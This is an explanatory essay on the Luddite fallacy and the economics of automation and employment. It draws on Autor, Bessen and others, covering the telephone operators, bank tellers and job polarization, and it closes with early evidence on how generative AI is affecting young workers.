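# Why There Are Still So Many Jobs: The Evidence Against the Luddite Fallacy

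## The Luddite fallacy and the long record of employment

The Luddite fallacy is the belief that labour-saving machines must lower total employment. It is named after the Luddites, English textile artisans of the early nineteenth century who tried to destroy some of the machines that were taking over their trade. The name is a little unfair to them, because an artisan can be right that a machine will end his own job. The fallacy is to conclude from this that machines must reduce employment overall. Much of the modern evidence against that conclusion comes from David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his co-authors.

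### The argument and its weak premise

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Machines cut the labour that goes into each unit of output.
2. The amount of output that people want is fixed.
3. So total employment falls.

Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, accepts the first premise. Firms buy tractors, assembly lines and spreadsheets to save labour, and the machines do save it. Simple arithmetic shows the error in the second premise. Let *a* be the labour in each unit of output, *Y* the number of units and *L* total employment, so that *L* = *a* × *Y*. Suppose a machine halves the labour needed to make a shirt. If people buy the same number of shirts, half the shirtmakers lose their jobs, but if people buy twice as many, none do. Employment falls only when *a* falls faster than *Y* rises, and the Luddite argument concludes that it must fall only by assuming that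 *Y* is fixed.

Economists call that second premise the lump of labour fallacy. It assumes that there is a fixed amount of work to do, so any work done by a machine or another worker is lost to everyone else. The British economist David Schloss named the fallacy in 1891 and thought it "utterly untenable". *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) notes that he gave no explicit reason. Modern consumer theory offers one: higher productivity lets people buy more, and people always want more, so there will always be more work.

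Autor and colleagues offer this defence but say it is weaker than it looks. Labour demand keeps pace with productivity only if workers' share of income holds steady, and in the United States that share has fallen since the early 2000s. They add that labour demand could shrink even if the amount of work is not fixed, because machines may become the cheaper way to do tasks, including the extra tasks that come with extra output. They cite the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared workers to farm horses. Horses could lose their place on the farm without any fall in demand for ploughing, because tractors could do the work instead.

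In the equation, *L* can fall even if *Y* grows without limit, provided *a* falls fast enough. Refuting the lump of labour therefore defeats the Luddite argument that employment has to fall, but leaves open whether it will. That depends on whether *Y* grows faster than *a* falls, and there are figures on this for the past century.

### The record since 1900

The biggest case is farming, which employed 41% of the American workforce in 1900 and only 2% in 2000, mostly because of machinery and other new technology. If demand were fixed for anything, it should be for food, since people can eat only so much, and Autor notes that households came to spend a smaller share of their income on it. Yet the employment-to-population ratio, the share of people with a paid job, rose over the twentieth century. Unemployment went up and down with the business cycle but showed no long-run increase.

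Autor also estimates how far demand grew. In 1915 the average American worker earned $633 a year, or $14,711 in 2015 dollars. In April 2015 the average private-sector worker outside farming earned $858 a week, and would have needed about 17 weeks to earn $14,711. If Americans had still wanted only what a worker could buy in 1915, the average worker of 2015 could have stopped working for the year at the end of April. Hardly anyone did, and Autor infers that people's wants grew along with their productivity. The estimate is rough. A price index that spans a century compares two baskets of goods with little in common, and someone earning half the average wage would need 34 weeks. But the error would have to be enormous for demand not to have grown.

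The same series now run to November 2026. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the US government's monthly jobs report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives the October figures in the table below. The averages for 2024 and 2025 come from the Bureau's annual tables, and the November figures come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes the Bureau's data. The labour force is everyone aged 16 or over who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without work, and the participation rate is the labour force as a share of the population.

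| | 2024 average | 2025 average | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-to-population ratio | 60.1% | 59.7% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 62.4% | 61.9% | 61.8% |

The United States does not have mass unemployment. About 163.6 million Americans had work in October 2026. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats monthly changes smaller than about 122,000 as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

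The employed share of the population rose during the twentieth century, peaked in 2000 at a little under 65%, and is now several points lower. Part of the decline is due to ageing, because the Bureau includes retired people in the population. The unemployment rate alone can miss such a decline. It was 4.0% in both 2024 and November 2026, while the employed share fell by 0.8 percentage points, or roughly 2.2 million people at today's population.

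Those people left the labour force, so they dropped out of the unemployment count. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 over the month and 1 million over the year. Elise Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, wrote that unemployment had fallen for the "wrong" reasons. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, called the same report "awesomely strong" because he thought employers had nearly run out of people to hire. Labour that scarce should push up real wages, but hourly pay rose by 3% over the year while inflation was 3.7%, which fits Gould's reading better. Neither reading addresses whether machines are responsible.

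### Hours, women and prime-age men

An employment ratio is based on the number of people employed, and the Bureau counts anyone who did any paid work during the survey week. The ratio therefore doesn't reflect the fall in working hours over the past century. Autor acknowledges that people in rich countries work fewer hours a year than they did a century ago, take more holidays and retire earlier relative to when they die. Some of the gain from machines went into working less, and to that extent the demand for labour, in hours per person, has fallen.

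Autor sees shorter hours as a choice that people made with their higher incomes. He denies that this shows their wants are running out, since they spend much of their free time shopping, travelling and eating out. That seems right for most of the change, but less so for the 4.8 million Americans who were working part time in October 2026 and would have preferred full-time jobs. Shorter weeks also absorbed only part of the gain in the 17-week estimate. The average private-sector working week is now 34.4 hours, and the 1915 week would have had to exceed 100 hours for shorter weeks alone to have absorbed the whole gain.

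Women's entry into paid work also complicates the record. Employment statistics count a restaurant cook but not a woman who cooked and sewed for her family in 1900, so some of the century's rise in employment was work that moved from the home into the market. The rise therefore overstates how much new work there was, but it is, if anything, stronger evidence against a fixed lump of labour, because the economy took in a vast number of additional workers during the same decades in which it mechanised. By October 2026 women held 50.1% of nonfarm payroll jobs. If the amount of work were fixed, each of those women would have displaced another worker, and total employment could not have risen as a share of the population.

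The record is least reassuring for men, whose employment did fall. In the 1950s nearly every American man of prime working age, 25 to 54, had a job or was looking for one. In April 2026, according to the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM), 87% of prime-age men had a job, compared with 75% of prime-age women. Some of the other 13% of men were looking for work, but the unemployment rate excludes the many who were not. AIBM also reports that the share of young men neither in school nor seeking work doubled from 4% in 1990 to 8% in 2024. Retirement cannot explain a decline in these age groups.

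It is hard to say whether technology can explain the decline. Autor lists computers, trade, offshoring, weaker unions and changes in the minimum wage among the forces that reshaped the American labour market after 1980, and thinks it would be foolish to single out one. But the decline does show that a steady unemployment rate doesn't mean everyone whose work disappeared found other work.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

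Economists and officials have had nearly the same argument before. "The Automation Jobless", a story in *TIME* magazine on 24 February 1961, acknowledged that service and office jobs had so far made up for many of the losses in factories. But it warned that automation had begun to remove office jobs too, and that the new industries of the day, unlike those of the past, had few openings for unskilled workers. This was a better argument than the Luddite one because it did not depend on there being a fixed amount of work, only on a shortage of new jobs that displaced people could do.

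In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to examine whether productivity was growing so fast that it would outstrip the demand for labour. Its 1966 report, which Autor quotes, concluded that "the basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work." The commissioners thought that technology helped determine which places, industries and people unemployment would hit, but that how many people lost work, and for how long, depended far more on the general level of demand for goods and services.

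The commission was right about total employment, at least for the rest of the century, but it still saw risks for displaced workers. According to a newspaper summary at the time, its members recommended a guaranteed minimum income for every family, government jobs as a last resort for the long-term jobless, two years of free community or vocational college, a full federal employment service, and local economic development sponsored by the regional Federal Reserve Banks. These proposals are consistent with the commission's finding that automation posed no threat to employment. If technology eliminates "jobs, not work", the person who loses a job and the person who gets the new one may be different people.

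### Telephone operators: jobs, tasks and workers

A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine can usually do only some of them. Automation can have different effects on the tasks, the jobs and the workers who hold those jobs. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) follows all three through one of the largest automation projects in modern history, the replacement of American telephone operators by mechanical switches.

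In 1920, about 2% of working women in the United States were telephone operators, as were 4% of young, white, American-born working women. They connected each call by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. The method scaled badly because each new subscriber added a possible connection to every existing one. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant telephone company, moved more than half of the national network to dial telephones, which let callers make the connection themselves.

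The new equipment replaced operators only in switching local calls. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, which were harder and went to older, more experienced women. Because the network was growing at the same time, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930, before falling to 153,000 in 1940. The increase in the national total by 1930 therefore hid the jobs lost to dialling.

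In each city, the switch from manual to dial telephone service took a few minutes on a single day, and AT&T's regional companies chose the day for each exchange. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross used these differences in timing to compare cities before and after the change with cities that had not yet made it. Their sample included about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Bigger cities tended to switch earlier, so they adjusted for population, and they checked that employment, marriage and school enrolment had been moving in parallel before the change.

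After a city switched to dial service, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working there as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80%. Annual turnover had been as high as 40%, so many women held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have taken away a potential first job from as many as 10 to 15% of women in the most affected birth cohorts.

To learn what happened to the women already working as operators, the researchers had to trace them from one census to the next, which was difficult because most changed their surnames when they married. Using family trees that amateur genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch, they linked 16,253 operators from the 1920 census to the 1930 census, and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940. They then compared operators in cities that switched with operators elsewhere, and with working women of similar age and family situation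 in the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, the operators whose cities had switched were less likely to be operators and less likely to be working at all. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Some had found other jobs in the telephone industry. Older women in particular had left the workforce.

By contrast, the employment rate of the young women who came after them did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, and more went into food service, at lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's wages dropped significantly, although wage data for the period are limited. Much of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which they interpreted as new work rather than a reshuffling of old jobs.

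Telephone operating was only one occupation, and Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that software, robots and artificial intelligence could directly affect a much larger share of employment than the dial telephone did. The recovery also did not happen everywhere. In cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, and in those where the Great Depression had left demand slack, the loss of operator jobs appears to have outweighed the growth of other work for young women. The commission of the 1960s had expected something like this, because it considered the general level of demand more important to employment than technology.

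## How automation can raise the demand for labour

Telephone operators continued to handle the calls that dial equipment could not. Autor uses leftover tasks like these to explain why so many jobs survive. He argues that when machines do some tasks, the tasks they cannot do generally become more valuable. Economists call this complementarity, meaning that improving one input, such as a machine, makes another, such as a worker, more valuable. For instance, a builder who can dig foundations in a day instead of a month gets much more out of a good surveyor.

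### The O-ring model

Autor illustrates the idea with a model by the economist Michael Kremer, from Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The O-ring was a cheap rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger. It hardened in the cold before a launch in 1986, and its failure destroyed the shuttle. Kremer wanted to describe production in which a mistake at any one step can ruin the whole product. Leaving aside capital and the size of the firm, output in his model is proportional to

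*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where each *q* is the share of the product's full value that survives that step on average. A *q* of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5% of its value.

Suppose there are five steps, and a person does the last one. The person improves from 0.90 to 0.99, perhaps by taking more care. The benefit depends on how reliable the other four steps are:

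| Other four steps | Output, person at 0.90 | Output, person at 0.99 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 each | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.059 |
| 0.99 each | 0.865 | 0.951 | 0.086 |

The same improvement is worth nearly 50% more when the other steps are reliable, because good work at the last step is less often wasted on a product that is already spoiled. If machines made the other steps reliable, they have raised the value of the person's skill.

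Kremer's model describes people working with other people. He used it to explain why firms with skilled staff pay the most for one more skilled worker, and why small differences in skill could produce large differences in income between countries. Autor extended the model to machines. The model also concerns the quality of labour more than the quantity. Kremer assumes that a firm cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones, so the model explains why a firm would pay a careful worker more, but not why it would hire more workers.

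Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that because workers have limited hours, a machine that takes over one task lets them spend longer on the others and do them better. Labour income can therefore rise under partial automation. They conclude that the common method of predicting job losses by adding up the tasks a machine could do overstates displacement when the tasks in a job depend on one another.

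They also find that automating one task changes the return to automating the rest. In the table, the gain of 0.086 from a more careful worker is also the gain from replacing a worker at 0.90 with a machine at 0.99. Reliable machines elsewhere in the process make the last human step more valuable, but they also make it more worthwhile to automate.

### Prices and demand

Even if the remaining human tasks gain value, fewer people may do them. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in that position might have less work, and that there might be fewer of them. If each case takes a tenth of the labour, the number of cases has to rise tenfold to keep every lawyer busy.

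Whether it does depends partly on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a machine halves both the labour in each unit and the price. The quantity sold is multiplied by 2^*e*, and employment in the industry by half of that, or 2^(*e*−1):

- If *e* is 0.5, employment is 0.71 times what it was.
- If *e* is 1, employment does not change.
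- If *e* is 1.5, employment is 1.41 times what it was.

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derives the general rule that a one percent rise in output per worker changes employment by *e* − 1 percent, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand. The rule assumes that competition forces firms to pass all savings on to customers and that labour is the only cost. Both assumptions favour employment growth. If wages are only half the cost of a product, halving the labour needed per unit cuts the price by a quarter at most, and *e* has to exceed about 2.4 before employment grows.

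Demand has sometimes been elastic enough for an industry to need more labour as it automated. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost 30-fold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour by the end. Population and incomes also grew, so lower prices explain only part of the rise in consumption.

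It didn't last. Bessen's explanation is that people value different uses of a product differently. When cloth is expensive, they buy a first set of clothes and little else, and a lower price opens up many new uses, such as curtains. Once they have the clothes and the curtains, a further price cut sells hardly any more cloth. He estimated the elasticity near the start and end of the record for three industries:

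| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Employment rose and then fell as demand for cloth became less elastic. American mills weaving broad cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although imports account for some of the loss. Bessen's elasticity estimates deserve some caution because he assumed a particular statistical distribution for the values people place on cloth, one that always makes demand elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones. He could use the data to estimate when demand changed, but his assumption guaranteed that it would change at some point. The recorded rise and fall in employment does not depend on that assumption.

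Preserving jobs could require a higher elasticity with AI than it did with older machines. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI applicants compete with people for vacancies. At an elasticity of 1.5, the simple rule predicts more jobs, but unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. It rises by only 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8. The simple rule assumes that people do all the extra work, but in the simulation AI also fills some of the new positions.

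### Where the savings go

An industry can shrink without total employment shrinking, because customers who pay less for one thing have more to spend on others. What they buy depends on income elasticity, the percentage change in purchases when income rises by one percent. The shrinking share of household income spent on food suggests that its income elasticity is low. By contrast, Autor notes that medical technology improved and people spent a growing share of their income on health care. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) similarly contrasts health care with goods such as cars and fridges, which richer households do not necessarily want more of.

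Some of the new spending goes to businesses that grow up around the new technology. In the 1920s, cars destroyed the trades that served horses, but drivers wanted motels and fast food. Other spending is unrelated to the technology. Autor's examples are restaurant meals, cleaning, haircare and personal fitness, services that the economist William Baumol would have called "technologically lagging" because their productivity grows slowly.

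A small example shows how jobs can move to such services. Suppose 50 workers make chairs and 50 cut hair, each producing one chair or one haircut a day. A machine then doubles each chairmaker's output. If people want equal numbers of chairs and haircuts, 33 workers will end up making about 67 chairs and 67 workers will give 67 haircuts. Hairdressing gains 17 jobs although its productivity has not risen.

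The example assumes that former chairmakers find work as hairdressers and that customers do not switch heavily to chairs, which are now cheap relative to haircuts. Autor states the second condition as an elasticity of substitution of one or less, meaning that when haircuts become one percent more expensive relative to chairs, the ratio of haircuts to chairs that people buy falls by no more than one percent.

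### Who gains

Autor argues that a worker's gain from automation depends on whether the machine complements the worker's own tasks, how easily other people can enter the occupation, and how demand responds to lower prices and higher incomes.

A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator does not meet the first condition, and his wages will generally fall. Someone who can drive the excavator may still gain little if plenty of other people can learn to do so. Autor gives estate agents as an extreme case of easy entry. When American house prices rose, so many people became agents that their average earnings did not rise, according to a study by the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti. A farmhand who could drive a tractor had a useful skill, but demand for food grew too slowly to keep most farm workers in farming.

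### Bank tellers and cash machines

The best-known example of automation preserving jobs comes from American banks. The number of cash machines rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. These machines took over much of the tellers' work, yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives two reasons. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Tellers also had less cash to count, so they spent more time on "relationship banking", the banks' term for getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them loans and other services.

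Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers in an urban bank branch fell from 20 to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The new branches made up for most of this reduction, leaving about 7% fewer urban tellers (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). The number of branches would have had to grow by 54% to make up for all of it. Nationally, there were more tellers in 2010 than in 1980, but they were a smaller share of the workforce. This suggests that the job survived automation, which is a weaker result than automation creating jobs.

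Deregulation also contributed to the new branches. Autor mentions a wave of it that allowed banks to open more, and Bessen gave it part of the credit in remarks that appear in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. Neither Autor's article nor Bessen's separates its effect from that of cash machines. If deregulation would have produced most of the branches anyway, then the machines mainly reduced the number of teller jobs, and deregulation hid the loss by adding branches.

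Bessen also says that banks opened branches to win market share. A branch can take customers from a rival even if the demand for banking does not grow, and a town can support only a limited number of such branches.

The number of tellers has since fallen sharply. The table combines two series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. One column uses the Bureau's survey of employers, from *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and the May 2011 and May 2020 rounds. The other uses its employment projections, from the 2012 edition of *Tellers*, a later edition and the August 2026 edition.

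| Year | Employer survey | Employment projections |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 607,960 | |
| 2010 | | 560,000 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | |
| 2020 | 423,570 | 432,500 |
| 2025 | | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | | 294,500 |

Teller employment fell by 39% between 2010 and 2025. The employer survey shows that it was already falling before 2010, so the decline was under way when Bessen and Autor published in 2015. In March 2012 the Bureau expected 567,300 tellers in 2020, about 135,000 more than there were, although it warned that online banking would reduce demand for them.

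The Bureau now attributes the decline to technology. Customers who can deposit a cheque by phone have less reason to visit a branch, and the number of branches is falling. It also expects fewer tellers in each branch, because newer cash machines can issue debit cards and video kiosks let one teller serve customers in several places. In the 1990s, growth in the number of branches offset the fall in tellers per branch, but now both are falling.

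This is consistent with Bessen's account of 1988 to 2004 and fits his later work on cotton and steel, where rising demand offset the labour saved for a time and then no longer did. But it makes tellers a poor example of automation leaving jobs intact. Autor had warned against treating the case as typical.

Complementarity may still have helped the tellers who remain. Their median pay rose from 71% of the median for all workers in 2010 to 84% in 2025. Gans, drawing on work by Autor and Neil Thompson, notes that wages can rise while employment falls if machines take over the less expert part of a job. But the Bureau still lists a high school diploma and short on-the-job training as the typical entry requirements, so a general rise in low pay could explain the change just as well as new expertise.

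### Leontief's horses

Complementarity protects labour only while production needs some task that people do more cheaply than machines. In the O-ring example, once machines do all five steps, no human step is left to gain value. Leontief's comparison of workers to farm horses would then apply. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he wrote that the role of humans as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish".

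The history of horses makes the comparison stronger than it first sounds. Railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, but the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. An observer in 1900 could have pointed to sixty years of new technology and rising horse numbers. Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and the horse population fell by 85% between 1910 and 1960, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

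Economists usually reply that people, unlike horses, can move into new tasks. Workers' share of income has both risen and fallen over the decades, and the range of work has widened, because new tasks needed scarce human expertise. Autor and colleagues point out that if machines only took tasks away, the share should have fallen more or less steadily and people should have crowded into an ever narrower range of work. Leontief's timing was also poor, because American unemployment stopped rising from one business cycle to the next after it passed 10% in 1982.

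Unlike horses, people can also own the machines. Autor notes that in simple economic models workers own the capital, so automation cannot impoverish them. He allows that the returns could instead go to a few people, and cites models in which automation enriches one generation at the expense of later ones unless the government taxes capital appropriately. Ownership can provide an income, but a person who lives on dividends from a robot factory may still be unable to find work.

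The reply about new tasks is good evidence against Leontief's forecast for the twentieth century, but it doesn't rule out the outcome he predicted. People have to be able to do the new tasks more cheaply than machines can, and flexibility alone doesn't ensure that. Bessen argued in 2015 that salespeople and doctors would keep their advantage, but he relied on a prediction about technology rather than a result in economics: computer scientists didn't expect machines to acquire human qualities such as a bedside manner soon.

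Falling wages would not necessarily solve the problem either. A low enough wage might keep people in work, but Autor and colleagues acknowledge that if machines could do more and more tasks, competition could push pay down towards the falling cost of renting a machine, which might be less than a person needs to live on. Autor argued in 2015 that no economic law guarantees every adult a living from work.

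## Job polarization and the limits of automation

Automation can change which jobs exist without changing how many there are. From about 1980, employment in the United States grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle, a pattern economists call job polarization. Autor's explanation starts with what computers could and could not do.

### Routine, abstract and manual tasks

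Until machine learning became common, a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write down every step. In 2003 Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called tasks that meet this condition "routine". Calculating a payroll is routine because its rules are complete. Cleaning hotel rooms may be dull, but it isn't routine in this sense, because every guest leaves a different mess and nobody can write complete instructions for dealing with it.

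Firms had a strong reason to give such work to computers. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Autor cites, estimated that the cost of a standard set of computations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, with most of the fall coming after 1980. Autor, Levy and Murnane divided the work that computers could not take over into abstract and manual tasks:

| Task | What it requires | Typical work | Usual pay |
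|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Following rules that someone can write out in full | Bookkeeping, filing, repetitive assembly | Middle |
| Abstract | Problem-solving, intuition, creativity, persuasion | Management, the professions, technical work | High |
| Manual | Adapting to the situation, recognising objects and speech, dealing with people in person | Cleaning, food service, home health care, security | Low |

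Computers replaced clerks and machine operators in the middle of the pay scale, but they complemented managers and professionals and had little direct effect on cleaners and cooks.

### The shrinking middle

The employment figures fit this account. Four middle-skill groups (sales staff, office workers, production and repair workers, and operators and labourers) made up 60% of American non-farm employment in 1979, 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012. The share in low-paid service jobs was flat from 1959 to 1979 and then grew rapidly.

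Between 1993 and 2010, the middle-paid occupations' share of employment also fell in all 16 European countries that Autor examines, by amounts ranging from 4.9 percentage points in Portugal to 14.9 in Ireland. The shares of low-paid and high-paid occupations both rose in every country. He infers that the countries shared some causes, but that no single cause can explain why the changes differed so much in size.

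The European evidence for growth in low-paid jobs is weaker than the evidence for decline in middle-paid ones. *The Polarization Myth* (2019) covers Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom from 1992 to 2015, and ranks jobs by education, prestige and job satisfaction as well as earnings. In Germany, Spain and Sweden, the best jobs grew most and the worst grew least under every ranking. The United Kingdom polarized only in the ranking by earnings. But the employment share of production workers and office clerks fell in all four countries, as Autor's account predicts.

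Routine occupations can shrink without mass layoffs. *The Anatomy of Polarization* (2026) uses records that follow French workers from 1984 to 2021. Polarization in France began after 1994 and came mostly from a collapse in the number of people entering routine jobs, especially office jobs, rather than from workers moving between occupations.

### Why pay did not polarize

Employment grew at both ends of the scale over the three decades from 1979, but pay rose fastest only at the top. Autor attributes this difference to the same conditions that determine who gains from automation generally.

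Computers let professionals spend less time gathering information and more time using it, and demand for their services grew at least as fast as their output. New competitors were slow to enter the professions because training can take five to ten years. Young American men were especially slow to respond. College graduates supplied about 40% of the hours worked by men with less than ten years' experience in 1975, and almost the same share in 2005.

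Computers do little to help cleaners do their work. Demand for cleaning rises as people get richer, but almost anyone can become a cleaner, which holds down pay. Wages in manual occupations rose in the 1990s, when employers were short of workers, but fell after 2000, even though employment in these occupations was growing faster than before. Autor's "strong hunch" was that people who had lost middle-skill jobs, or could no longer find them, took manual work instead.

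### The dispute over wages

Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), in *Don't Blame the Robots*, rejected polarization as an explanation for growing wage inequality. By their count, high-wage occupations rose from 20.9% of American employment in 1959 to 25.2% in 1979 and 33.0% in 1999. CEPR's summary of the same name notes that middle-wage occupations' share was shrinking through most of this period. Yet pay rose quickly for nearly everyone from the 1950s to the 1970s and became much more unequal only from the 1980s, so the steady shrinking of the middle is a poor explanation for the change.

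Mishel and his co-authors also argued that low-wage service jobs did not begin to grow until the 2000s. Autor replied that this contradicted all the other work he knew of that used contemporary occupation codes, and he blamed their adjustments to the data. But he called most of their critique extremely careful and agreed that the main issue was how much occupational change could explain about wages. The critics have the stronger case on that issue, because Autor's own account gives reasons why growth in low-wage jobs would not raise their pay. Polarization in employment therefore cannot by itself explain how wages changed.

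His account also didn't explain why growth in high-wage occupations slowed. Mishel and colleagues found that these occupations gained only one more percentage point between 1999 and 2007. Autor ranked occupations by their 1979 pay and found no relative growth in the top fifth over the same years. Mishel took an earlier version of this finding as a concession, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Broadening Agreement That Job Polarization Wasn't Present in the United States* presents it as agreement that jobs did not polarize in the 2000s.

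One possible explanation was that computers had begun to replace professionals. Autor doubted this because firms would then have been spending heavily on computers, but investment in information equipment and software was only 3.5% of GDP in early 2014, about the same as in 1995. Spending is an imperfect test, however, because when the price of computing falls quickly, firms can do much more computing without their spending rising as a share of GDP. Autor suspected instead that the collapse of the dot-com boom had reduced demand for skilled workers, and thought the financial crisis and Chinese imports had also affected the labour market.

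### The 2015 forecasts

Autor predicted in 2015 that employment polarization would not continue indefinitely. He expected many middle-skill jobs to survive because firms could not give the technical part to a machine and the rest to a low-paid worker without a substantial loss of quality. A radiology technician, for example, has to operate the equipment and also deal with frightened patients. Electricians and plumbers likewise combine technical knowledge with solving unexpected problems. Autor cautioned that the survival of these jobs depended on whether American schools and training programmes could produce enough people with both kinds of skill.

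The first forecast came true. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) conclude in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* that the American labour market is no longer polarizing. In an earlier version (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024), they sort jobs into three pay groups and find strong polarization from 2000 to 2010, unlike Mishel, and a much weaker form from 2010 to 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid jobs each lost about 2 percentage points of employment, and high-paid jobs gained slightly more than 4. Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics grew from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.

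But polarization ended because growth in low-paid service jobs stalled in the early 2010s, not because middle-paid jobs recovered. The share of employment in office and administrative jobs fell by 22% between 2012 and 2022. Deming and colleagues attribute the stall in service jobs mainly to labour shortages and rising pay for low-paid work, and only indirectly, if at all, to technology. The change may not be permanent. *Job Polarization in the US in the Twenty-First Century* (Dwyer, 2025) describes continuing pressure towards polarization, interrupted by periods of upgrading.

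The second forecast is harder to check, because employment shares do not show whether surviving jobs have kept their mix of tasks. Autor expected only "a significant stratum" of middle-skill jobs to persist, which is compatible with much further decline.

### Polanyi's paradox

Both forecasts depended on machines continuing to do poorly at work that people do by feel. Autor called this difficulty Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell". People can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, recognise a bird at a glance or write a persuasive paragraph, but they cannot state the rules they follow, so a programmer who has to write down those rules cannot automate the task.

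The paradox also explains why computers could do arithmetic long before they could cross a cluttered room. People invented formal reasoning and gave it explicit rules, but their ability to see and move evolved without anyone having to write the rules down.

Autor described two ways round the problem. One is to control the environment so that a machine faces few unexpected conditions. Robots installed windscreens on assembly lines, but repair shops still used technicians, because each damaged car is different. In warehouses that used the Kiva system, which Amazon bought in 2012, robots carried shelves across a level floor and people picked the goods off them. Google's self-driving car relied on detailed maps people had prepared by hand, and a human had to take over when the road did not match the map.

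The other way is machine learning, in which engineers give a program examples instead of rules. Suppose a programmer defines a chair as an object with legs, a seat and a back. This definition excludes chairs without backs, but if the programmer makes the back optional, the definition includes some small tables. A machine-learning system instead infers from thousands of labelled pictures which features make an object likely to be a chair.

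In 2015 Autor found the results of machine learning inconsistent. IBM's Watson had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but had also given Toronto as the answer to a question about US cities. He did not expect machines to overcome most of Polanyi's paradox soon, and called the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgement and common sense "immense".

That assessment is now out of date for work done on a screen. AI systems write persuasive paragraphs, identify birds from photographs and develop hypotheses, all of which Autor gave as examples of tacit work. They also do analysis that governments used to hire economists for. Jason Furman, a former chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, said in October 2026 that he would choose current AI systems over 20 staff members who had or were pursuing PhDs. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he defends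 the remark but acknowledges that many friends and former colleagues disliked it. Physical work in unfamiliar surroundings has proved harder to automate.

The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks is a poor guide to which workers AI will affect. Earlier software could not do abstract work because nobody could write rules for it, but machine learning does not need written rules. Managers and professionals, who gained most from earlier computers, now do many tasks that AI can also do.

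### Employment since the arrival of generative AI

The most detailed evidence of an effect comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. After adjusting for changes that affected whole firms, they found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

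*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), revised in August 2026 with data through June, reports no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. But employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. The 19% is a relative gap, not the share of these workers who lost their jobs, and it could arise even if employment grew in both groups. If both had started at 100 and the less-exposed group had grown to 130, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 105.

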